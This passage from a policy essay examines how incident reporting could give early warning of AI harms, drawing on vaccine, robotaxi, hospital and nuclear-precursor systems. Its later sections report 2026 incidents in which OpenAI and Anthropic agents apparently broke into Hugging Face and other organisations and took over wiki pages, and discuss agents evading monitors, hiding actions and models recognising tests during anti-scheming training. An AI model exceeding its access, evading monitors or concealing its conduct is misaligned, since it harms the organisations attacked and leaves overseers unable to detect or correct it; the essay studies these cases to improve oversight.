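A new law, an easier form or a well-publicised lawsuit could double the share of harms reported from 2% to 4%. If harms stay at 100 a month, the office would then receive an average of four reports a month instead of two, just as if harms had doubled. The opposite error, missing a real increase, is worse. If harms double while the share reported halves, perhaps because company lawyers have become nervous, the office still receives an average of two reports a month. The office cannot tell these situations apart by studying the reports more closely. It needs outside information, such as figures on product use or a survey of how many people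 the product has hurt.

### Studying single cases

Counting incidents is little use when a harm is rare. By 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests in which police relied on facial recognition, far too few for monthly counts to give a useful warning. But investigators can learn a good deal from a single case, such as the Atlanta man's, if they establish whether the officers treated the match as proof, what information the software displayed about its reliability, and why nobody compared the two faces sooner.

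Counting harms doesn't explain them, even when they are common. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-records company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly flagging cases that doctors had already detected. A tally of missed patients could have shown that the tool worked badly, but someone had to look at its inputs to learn what to fix and to know that other products trained on hospital records might share the fault.

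Case studies need fewer reports than counting incidents does, but each report has to contain much more. An investigator may need the system's logs, the software version, and an account of what the people involved did. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, credits transport investigation boards with finding root causes that inform safety measures. Its paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) recommends a similar independent board for AI. California's four-item form would give such a board little information to start from.

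The cause of some harms is hard to establish from incident reports. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast car crashes, where it is usually fairly clear whether the vehicle failed, with social media, where researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. If a parent reports that an AI companion made a teenager lonelier, neither counting similar reports nor studying that family closely is likely to settle whether it did.

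### Vaccines, robotaxis and feeding tubes

Older reporting systems show how both methods work in practice. These systems clearly collected reports, but it is much harder to show that they reduced harm. The table describes the design of three of them.

| System | Who reports | What they report | Data on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, since 1990 | Manufacturers and health professionals must report some events; anyone may report | Illness after vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it | Doses given |
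| US crash-reporting order for automated vehicles, since 2021 | Companies that make or operate the vehicles | Crashes in which the automation was on within the 30 seconds before impact | None collected under the order |
| England's National Reporting and Learning System, 2003 to 2024 | Health service organisations and staff; compulsory for the most serious incidents from 2010 | Unintended events that harmed a patient or could have | Seldom available for the procedure concerned |

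The vaccine reporting system produced one of the clearest successes in drug-safety monitoring. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, went on sale in the United States in August 1998. By July 1999, after about 1.5 million doses, the system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with a dangerous bowel obstruction. Twelve of them had fallen ill within a week of a dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have done so by coincidence, but officials knew that only some cases were reported, so the true number could be higher. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine and compared affected infants with healthy ones. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield that October, and the eventual estimate was roughly one extra obstruction for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated.

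Harm from the vaccine fell because nobody received it any more. Besides the reports, this required the CDC to know how many doses doctors had given and how often the illness occurs naturally, and to have the authority and staff to run a proper study. The withdrawal also left American infants without a rotavirus vaccine until 2006.

Medicines usually leave the market far more slowly than this. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of adverse reactions. In 72% of cases the supporting evidence was individual case reports, so reporting clearly contributed to decisions. But the median gap between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over time. Some of the delay may come from poor analysis of the reports. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues,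 in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), describe RADAR, an American project in which academic researchers investigated drug reactions and found some serious ones sooner than the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did alone.

Automated vehicles are closer to the AI systems that lawmakers now worry about. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, issued its crash-reporting order in June 2021. The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, and NHTSA extended this to five days in 2025. The first data release listed 392 crashes in about ten months involving driver-assistance systems, which help a human driver, and 273 of them involved Teslas. NHTSA warned readers not to compare manufacturers using these counts. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they send crash data to the company automatically,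 whereas some competitors learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The counts therefore reflected differences in use, safety and reporting, which nobody could separate using the order's data alone.

The order also failed to produce an explanation in its best-known case. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The omission didn't affect crash counts, because the reports still recorded a crash with an injured pedestrian. But it hid the most useful fact, that the software had started a manoeuvre with a person under the car.

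California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software behaves after a collision. It later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports and admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more than the penalty did, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a big part of why Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo.

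The recall corrected a dangerous fault, so investigating an incident did make some vehicles safer. It is harder to say whether the order has reduced crashes overall, because it applied to the whole country at once, leaving no comparison group, and companies were improving their software throughout. The Cruise case also shows why a regulator should be able to check a company's account against another source. There was video, a crowded street, and more than one agency asking questions, whereas if a hospital or an employer leaves out an awkward detail, often no one else will know about it.

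England collected far more reports than either American system, but the results were disappointing. By the late 2010s, staff were sending the national system about two million reports a year. The agency that ran it found patterns and warned hospitals about them. One warning concerned feeding tubes that go through the nose to the stomach. If the tube ends up in a lung instead, liquid food can kill the patient. The health service understood the cause and the remedy, which is to check the tube's position before use, and issued national alerts in 2005, 2011 and 2013. Yet between September 2011 and March 2016, hospitals reported another 95 cases in which food or medicine had gone into the lungs, and 32 of those patients died.

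Staff had used more than three million tubes in that period, so the failure rate was around one in 32,000, and it might have been higher without the alerts. Even so, the service had learned what to do years before these patients were harmed. Hospitals had not changed their routines enough to make the check reliable, and more reports would not have helped with that.

The number of reports was also a poor measure of a hospital's safety. Howell and colleagues (2015) found no significant association between an English hospital's reporting rate and its mortality. A high rate can mean that many things go wrong or that staff are candid about them. A government that judged an AI reporting law by the number of reports would have the same difficulty.

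### Applying public-health methods to AI

Since 2025, several research groups have studied AI incidents using methods from disease surveillance, a field that has always had to work with incomplete reporting. Most of these groups use databases built from news coverage, because few regulators yet collect reports about AI.

Researchers can test the quality of those databases directly in California, because the state requires companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The database had no entries in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every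 month.

The researchers then used each series to assign every month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated". The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Someone relying on the press would therefore have known almost nothing about how the number of collisions was changing. The comparison is a little unfair, because the database never had more than four incidents in a month. With counts that small, the correlation would be weak even if journalists covered a random sample of crashes. But a regulator with only those counts would still know almost nothing about how the number of collisions was changing.

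Abraham and colleagues used the mileage figures to adjust for how much companies drove. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while companies drove more, and incidents per million miles appeared to fall. They attribute the incidents to the growth in driving rather than to worsening safety. However, the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are also consistent with no improvement.

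Deepfakes are harder to study because nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues estimated the availability of deepfake tools from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for availability and media attention, they found a lasting rise in reported incidents from March 2022, about a year before the raw numbers surged. The date held up when they varied their assumptions, but the policy label for the period after the rise depended on the classification scheme. Under their six-phase scheme, the period counts as "mitigated". Under a simpler scheme, they call the same months "unmitigated" because no intervention has been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level. The data can't settle which label is right, which a minister would want to know.

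Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate growth in harm from growth in use. Their main example is chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users seek support. They estimated the number of weekly chatbot users in the United States and multiplied it by the share of OpenAI's weekly users who, according to the company, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%). They then applied the rate at which OpenAI's models responded badly to such conversations in the company's published tests.

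| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | about 4 million | about 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses rose. Someone who looked only at the total would think the safeguards were getting worse, but they might miss more than a million additional bad responses if they looked only at the rate. After allowing for uncertainty in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 58.6% probability that use was rising while harm per use fell, and a 9.8% probability that both were rising. In the remaining 31.6%, the trends were too close to flat to classify.

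Even that may be too confident, because the whole fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's own tests, which used deliberately challenging conversations, and the researchers assumed that competitors' chatbots improved at the same pace. Incident reports contributed very little to the estimate. After the researchers removed duplicates and general commentary from the OECD's monitor, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They acknowledge that measuring such a private harm requires surveys and data from the companies. Individual cases were still informative. In several of the deaths that led to lawsuits, the person had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, and in August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over long conversations.

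A third approach avoids the need to know what share of harms people report. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, look at who the reporters are. If young men are 10% of a product's users but 30% of the people who report a certain harm, they are three times over-represented. A general increase in reporting would leave that ratio unchanged. It can mislead only if the group is more inclined to report than other people are, and the researchers show how to allow for this. If a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and its ratio of reports to true harms is at most b times the average, then

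relative risk ≥ β / b.

For example, if β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user. The test runs again after each new report, and it corrects for comparing many groups and for checking the data repeatedly.

Dai and colleagues tried this on the real sequence of American reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after Covid-19 vaccination. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the version of the test and how strict it was. The FDA added a warning to the vaccines in late June. This is the best evidence so far that a modest number of user reports can reveal which group a product is harming.

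The researchers had hindsight, though, because they already knew to look for myocarditis. Even without a vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so their over-representation did not prove that the vaccine was the cause. The method also requires knowing who uses the product. The CDC publishes vaccination figures by age and sex, but AI companies rarely publish comparable figures for their users. A related position paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), argues that user reports can also reveal problems nobody thought to look for, but it makes the case for such a system without testing one.

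### Do sector regulators already collect enough?

One might object that a normal technology needs no special reporting system, because the FDA already takes reports about medical devices, NHTSA about cars and aviation authorities about aircraft, and they can act on what they learn. Much of this is right. Gailmard and colleagues recommend sending reports about AI through existing channels where possible, so a report about a faulty diagnostic tool would go to the FDA. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, add that existing powers may be enough to address many of the risks that reports uncover. A hospital regulator would also understand hospitals better than a new AI office would.

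But existing systems often don't record enough information to tell whether AI contributed to an incident. Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 safety reports that the FDA had received about devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to 25% of the events, and in another 35% the report did not contain enough information to tell.

Many products also have no obvious regulator. As of May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to treat a mental health disorder, yet many Americans use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. A person harmed by one could complain to a consumer protection agency, but no health regulator routinely receives reports about these products.

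The remaining difficulty is that one general-purpose model can cause the same failure in several sectors. Suppose a fault in a widely used model doubles a harm in five sectors, raising reports to each sector's regulator from two a month to four. If each regulator sets its alarm at six reports a month, at least one alarm sounds in about 70% of months. In normal months, there is an 8% chance of at least one false alarm. If the regulators pool their reports and set a single alarm at 15, the false-alarm rate is the same, but they catch the rise in about 90% of months. They also see at once that the problem extends beyond one sector. When the fault affects only one sector, pooling catches it in about 23% of months instead of 27%, because reports from the other four make the rise harder to detect.

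Pooling reports brings a moderate gain, which depends on the reports being comparable. CSET warns that separate sector rules tend to produce inconsistent data, as they have in American healthcare, and proposes that one authority set minimum requirements for each agency to adapt. For most AI harms in this scenario, governments could have existing regulators ask which AI system and version was involved and send a copy of each report to a small central office, so they do not need to build a large new agency. The central office would take cases that belong to no regulator, and it would need the power to obtain usage figures from the companies.

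## What could reporting achieve if AI becomes transformative?

If AI transforms society within years, the main reason to collect incident reports is early warning. Governments would still want to know about wrongful arrests and faulty hospital software. But the greatest benefit would come from preventing a catastrophe that might happen only once, so nobody could learn about it by counting cases. The argument that reports could help has four premises:

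1. Catastrophes have precursors, which are lesser events that share a cause or a failed safeguard with them.
2. Developers notice the precursors.
3. Reports of them arrive in time.
4. Someone who receives the reports can act on them.

If any one of these fails, the report prevents nothing. Most of the evidence about precursors comes from nuclear power, where American regulators have searched for them systematically since 1979.

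### How the nuclear regulator rates close calls

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its precursor programme a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. The programme estimates how close each reported event came to damaging a reactor's core. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), contractors first screen the reports that plants must file, discarding about 85% of them. Analysts rule out some of the rest with simple calculations. For the remaining events, they use a computer model of the plant. They mark the equipment that failed as broken, leave everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculate the probability of core damage.

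Suppose a nuclear plant loses its main supply of cooling water. The backup pumps fail one time in 100, and operators fail to find another way to cool the reactor one time in 20. The probability of core damage is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. If the backup pumps were already broken that day, the probability is 0.05, or 100 times higher, even if the operators save the reactor and nobody is hurt in either case.

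The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in 1,000. Few reports need a close look. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counted 165 reports for 2024, of which analysts studied 24.

Adding up the precursors gives an estimate of how often a real accident should happen:

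accident frequency ≈ f₁ × p₁ + f₂ × p₂ + f₃ × p₃ + …

Here f is how often one type of precursor occurs per year of reactor operation, and p is the probability that the remaining safeguards fail when it does. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes the first results. Reviewers found 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They estimated 0.0023 severe accidents per reactor-year, or about one every six years for a fleet of 70 reactors. The estimate for 1980 and 1981, after the NRC had ordered many changes, was 0.00016, or about one every 90 years for the same fleet.

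These estimates used far more evidence than the period's single severe accident could provide, but they are less reliable than they look. A few events can account for most of the total. The NRC gives a probability of 0.4 to a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and 0.3 to a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, while no other event since 1973 exceeds 0.03. Analysts also left some events unrated. In 1990 they identified 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events, because these were impractical to analyse or the reports lacked information.

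Nobody can yet do this calculation for AI. An analyst rating the agents' breach of Hugging Face would need to know what catastrophe might have followed and how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Sattison argues that a precursor programme needs mature risk models, a steady supply of data and consistent criteria, and AI has none of these. The nuclear programme also had a great advantage because the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and can easily detect a failure to report.

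AI safeguards may also fail together. If three safeguards each fail one time in 10, and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if a developer uses copies of one AI model both to do a job and to watch for misconduct, a single flaw could defeat all three. If that happens one time in 50, all three fail together at least 20 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

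A regulator could still rank AI events roughly by asking which safeguards failed, how many remained, and whether the same flaw could defeat those too. An agent that evaded every monitor and stopped only because it had finished its task would rank as more serious than one that a second monitor caught, even if the agent that was caught had attempted something that sounds worse.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

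On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A gauge indicated that the system had plenty of water, so the operators switched off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a second valve to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and its core was undamaged.

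Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where Babcock & Wilcox had also supplied the reactor. The gauge misled the operators in the same way, and they cut back the emergency pumps. This reactor had been running at 97% of full power, the leak continued for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

Davis-Besse had reported its event, so a duty to report would not have helped. The supplier did not pass the lesson on to other plants. Joseph Kelly, an engineer there, proposed in November 1977 that the company give other plants clearer instructions about the pumps, and his colleague Bert Dunn wrote a more forceful memo in February 1978. The staff who dealt with customers worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem. They asked for a second opinion, but nobody settled the question before the accident at Three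 Mile Island. Dunn later told the Kemeny Commission, President Carter's inquiry, that his instructions would have reduced the accident to a minor incident. Newspapers made a similar claim about analyses the supplier had not shared. This prompted questions inside the regulator, and its staff replied in NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*.

The NRC also had a chance to act. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, raised concerns about Davis-Besse for months and finally met with two of the commissioners six days before the accident.

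The lesson seems to have worked once operators knew it. In February 1980, a relief valve stuck open at Crystal River in Florida, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, and about 70% of one set of instruments failed or became inaccurate. According to the NRC, the operator correctly decided that there was too little information to justify turning off the emergency pumps. This is only one case, and by then every reactor operator in the country had heard of Three Mile Island. But it shows that a simple change in instructions was enough, and that change could have reached Three Mile Island a year earlier.

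Precursor analysis might not have singled out Davis-Besse in time. The NRC later gave the 1977 event a probability of one in 1,000, the lowest value that counts as significant, and Rancho Seco's was 300 times higher. An official in 1978 with both ratings would have had good reason to worry about Rancho Seco first, and would have needed to act on many warnings to be sure of acting on the Davis-Besse one.

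### Do small accidents predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still quote. For every workplace accident that caused a major injury, he wrote, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. If something similar held for AI, governments could estimate the risk of catastrophe by counting small failures.

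Heinrich's critics doubt both the numbers and the conclusion. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, pointed out that Heinrich's original records have disappeared, so nobody can check the ratio. The ratio also can't be the same for every hazard, since falls from roofs are fatal far more often than cuts from hand tools. Injury counts can also be misleading. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had relied on its injury rate as a measure of safety. Preventing slips and falls had improved that rate but did little to stop workers from overfilling a tower with flammable liquid.

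A narrower version of Heinrich's idea has held up better. Linda Bellamy studied thousands of serious Dutch workplace accidents and found in 2015 that lesser accidents can reveal the causes of fatal ones if both involve the same hazard. The nuclear programme also works this way, rating a harmless pump failure but not a worker's broken ankle.

A rise in the total number of AI incidents is very weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Most of those incidents might be deepfakes and chatbot errors, which share few causes with an agent escaping its developer's control. Ten reports of agents disabling the software that monitors them would be more informative about that risk than 10,000 complaints about wrong answers.

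A harder question is whether the gravest AI failures would have precursors at all. The history of nuclear power is fairly encouraging. Before Chernobyl exploded in 1986, tests at Ignalina in Lithuania had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase power in that type of reactor. Before a tsunami flooded Fukushima in 2011, a storm had flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. Counting Davis-Besse, each of the three best-known reactor accidents had a precursor. But people recognized the full importance of these precursors after the accidents, when they knew what to look for. With thousands of reports to search, they would probably have found something resembling almost any accident.

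Other failures happen without smaller ones first. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, and no earlier test had shown otherwise. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An AI system could likewise gain an ability that makes a previously harmless tendency disastrous, with no smaller incident for anyone to report beforehand.

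The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that when the parts of a complex system depend closely on one another, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresees. Jackson (2026) draws on this argument in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* and expects "normal AI accidents" as companies connect agents to systems that are already complicated. Each component failure might be reported, yet nobody might recognise that the combination was dangerous until it happened.

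The control incidents of 2026 are modest evidence for the first premise. They show that agents sometimes exceed their limits well before they can cause a catastrophe, so at least some routes to disaster have early stages. They can't show what share of routes do. For routes without early stages, governments would have to rely on safeguards that work without a warning.

### Would developers notice?

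Developers run the systems and hold the logs, so they are best placed to notice precursors. They still miss some and keep quiet about others, as the late disclosures of 2026 showed.

More worryingly, a capable system might hide what it does. If systems get better at hiding their actions as they become more dangerous, the number of reports could stay flat while the danger grows. Suppose agents try to evade their monitors 100 times a month and developers catch 40% of the attempts. A year later, they try 400 times a month and developers catch 10%. Both months produce 40 reports, so an official reading them would think nothing had changed.

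Researchers have already seen a mild version of this problem. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reported that the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests. But the training also made the models more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and further experiments suggested that this recognition explained part of the improvement. Developers who looked only at the lower rate would have overestimated how much safer the model had become.

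Concealment is less of a problem while AI systems are less capable. A system has to be quite capable to hide what it did from skilled investigators who can read its logs, and less capable systems are likely to try and fail first. Reports of those failures would show which tasks and kinds of training lead to attempts at concealment. Reports are therefore most valuable before systems become good at hiding, which is a reason not to postpone a reporting law until AI looks more dangerous.

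Developers can also estimate how many violations they miss by having people or AI systems plant some and counting how many the monitors catch. If monitors catch 45 of 50 planted violations, the developer has some reason to think they catch about 90% of similar real ones. But real violations could be subtler, so 90% is probably too optimistic. Reports from outsiders also help, because a system that deceives its own developer may still leave traces on the servers of a company it attacks.

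Reporting would not reliably expose a system that could fool both its developer and everyone else, and a long run of months without alarming reports would wrongly reassure people.

### How fast would a warning have to travel?

The reactors at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island changed very little in the 18 months between the two events, so the lesson of the first still applied when the second happened. AI systems change much faster, so lessons from their incidents may become outdated sooner.

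One measure of that change is the "time horizon" used by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR calculated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time were longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, which uses an 80% success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months. Over the longer period from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

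If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d).

With a doubling time of four months, systems can do tasks 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times as long by the time a response comes six months after an event. The public will see California's first-year reports as a yearly summary, and an incident that is a year old by then would involve systems with one eighth of the current time horizon. The table gives the growth for other delays.

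| Delay between event and response | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days, California's reporting deadline | 1.05 times | 1.09 times | 1.12 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 18 months, from Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island | 5.9 times | 23 times | 71 times |

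These figures are uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best system it had tested had already reached at least that level. A correction to its method in March had also cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. Its tasks come mostly from software and research, and real jobs are messier. Above all, a system that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Its safeguards may have improved, and an old lesson may still apply if the new system shares the fault. The table shows how quickly a lesson could become out of date, and developers would have to check whether it had.

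Most of the delay would come after the report. In a hypothetical six-month response, a developer takes one month to notice an event and half a month to report it, officials take two months to investigate and one and a half to decide, and the remedy takes one month. Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would save 12 days, or about 7% of the total. New York's tighter deadline is worth having, but faster investigations and decisions could save much more time.

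How much speed matters depends on how long the warnings last. Suppose a precursor occurs every three months on average, and each one has the same 26% chance of teaching its lesson as in the six-link example. A precursor helps only if the whole path fits into the time left before the catastrophe. If warnings begin W months before it and the path takes D months, with D shorter than W, the chance that at least one lesson arrives in time is

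1 − e^(−0.26 × (W − D) / 3).

This assumes that precursors occur independently of one another and at a steady rate.

| | Path takes 6 months | Path takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual scenario, with 36 months of warnings | 93% | 95% |
| Fast scenario, with 8 months of warnings | 16% | 41% |

In the gradual scenario, even a slow system would probably be enough to learn the lesson in time, so speeding it up adds almost nothing. In the fast scenario, the same speedup more than doubles the chance of success. Better investigation without the speedup helps less. If the chance of learning the lesson from each precursor rises from 26% to 50% but the path still takes six months, the overall chance of success reaches only 28%. Making both improvements raises it to 63%.

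The numbers are invented, and slightly different ones could mean that reporting had no chance of helping in the fast scenario. If warnings began only four months before the catastrophe, lessons that took six months to arrive would come too late, however many reports the developers sent. The nuclear programme would have struggled to meet such deadlines. Sattison recounts that its analysts skipped the precursors of 1982 and 1983 to catch up, and did not finish analysing them until 1997.

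### Would anyone act?

People often fail to act on good warnings. Babcock & Wilcox had Dunn's memo for 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, and Soviet officials knew about the control rod flaw for more than two years before Chernobyl. An AI company about to release a profitable model has a motive to treat a near miss as a solved problem, and a minister who has heard several false alarms may ignore the next warning. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that many researchers expect expensive restrictions to become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. If it takes actual harm, reports of harmless events may not persuade politicians.

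Officials do sometimes act quickly. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the dragging in San Francisco, and the White House's task force was considering mandatory reporting in the same month as Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications. Only the suspension restricted a dangerous system. California's motor vehicle department already had the power to suspend permits, and someone had been badly injured. A precursor has no victim to attract attention, so it matters even more that someone already has the authority and the duty to respond.

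Competition might also keep a warning from leading to action. A developer that pauses to fix a fault may lose customers and researchers to one that continues, and it may reasonably believe that the less careful company will then build the most powerful system. Countries face the same problem. Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in preparing for failure because each gains privately from speed, while the benefits of caution are spread across society. He also cites experiments with climate change games in which players must jointly pay to stay below a dangerous threshold. When players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed.

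Reporting can reduce this problem, partly because many responses to an incident don't require anyone to pause. If a developer learns how its agents escaped and the regulator passes on the details, competitors can fix the same weakness, and no company falls far behind. Where a pause is necessary, a regulator can impose it on every company in its jurisdiction that has the same fault. Reports might also give companies shared evidence about where the danger begins, which would reduce the uncertainty that ruined cooperation in the experiments, though nobody has tested this for AI.

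Jackson is more optimistic, arguing that managing risk can be a competitive advantage. He compares AI development to a sprint followed by a marathon. Whoever develops advanced AI first starts collecting its benefits but also bears the costs of its accidents, so a rival that arrives later and has fewer accidents could gain more overall. This is plausible if AI accidents are frequent and expensive and the race lasts long enough for the costs to add up, which makes the argument stronger in the gradual scenario. In the fast scenario, a company or government might expect the first arrival to gain a permanent lead, and lower accident costs later would not persuade it to wait.

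A domestic reporting law cannot make a foreign competitor stop. A government that receives a convincing warning could share it with a rival, since neither wants to lose control of its own systems, but the rival might suspect a trick. Reports can provide evidence for such talks, but the outcome would depend on diplomacy.

### What could a government do with a warning?

Only some responses to incident reports are fast enough for the fast scenario. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary American reporting hub and listed standards, guidance, notifications and new rules as possible responses, which take very different amounts of time. The times in this table are rough estimates for a government that has prepared.

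| Response | Time needed | What the government must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Warn other developers and likely targets | Days | Secure contacts and permission to share details |
| Obtain logs and question the developer's staff | Days to weeks | Power to demand records, and experts who can read them |
| Make the developer restrict a system or add a safeguard | Weeks | Legal power over the system |
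| Help hospitals, banks and utilities repair weaknesses | Weeks to months | Money and technical staff |
| Write a new binding rule | A year or more | A statute that permits it |

If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow at least eightfold before the last response arrived. That response suits the gradual scenario, where a rule prompted by one incident could still prevent many others. In the fast scenario, governments would depend on the first three responses.

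Reporting could give people more time to respond by collecting warnings earlier. Croxton and colleagues propose a hub that would accept reports of dangerous capabilities before anyone has used them. If a developer reported that a model could hack into power stations, for example, operators could start fixing the vulnerabilities before an AI agent or a criminal tried to exploit them.

They could also settle in advance who will do what. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps, such as a developer's plan that relied on a cloud provider to shut down servers when the provider's own plan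 did not mention it. Companies might have to deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act.

Such plans could remove weeks of argument from the decision stage. They would help less with a failure that no scenario covered, though responders would still know whom to call at each cloud provider and who may order a shutdown. Mengesha also acknowledges that companies resist fixed triggers because these limit their options.

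The most obvious gap today is in legal powers. SB 53 gives California's disaster agency reports but no power to halt a model. The European Commission has more power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. But that power is designed for models on the market. In the fast scenario, the most dangerous system might be one that a developer uses only internally to speed up its research, and it is much less clear that the Commission could make the developer switch it off.

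## Did the rules catch the AI control incidents of 2026?

As far as is publicly known, regulators received a formal report of only one of the year's best-known AI control incidents, and lawyers disagree about whether the law required it. OpenAI reported to the EU's AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. California's disaster agency concluded that state law did not require a report of the same breach. The model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally, and European law covers that kind of system least clearly.

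The table covers the cases with reasonably clear dates. Its last column refers to California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Whom the developer told | Who made it public | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, link to the breach on 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July; European Commission before publication | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | California: no, according to the state. EU: disputed |
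| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | 23 July | European Commission before publication | Anthropic, 30 July | California: no. EU: disputed |
| Anthropic model breaches a fourth | January 2026 | After a wider search; the July review missed it | Unclear | Anthropic, September | As above |
| OpenAI agents take over pages of a German wiki | 11 May–2 July 2026 | Unclear | No incident report to the EU | Outside researchers, early September | California: no. EU: unclear |
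| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a software registry | May 2026 | Unclear | No formal report to the EU by mid-September | Outside researchers, 11 September | EU: unclear |
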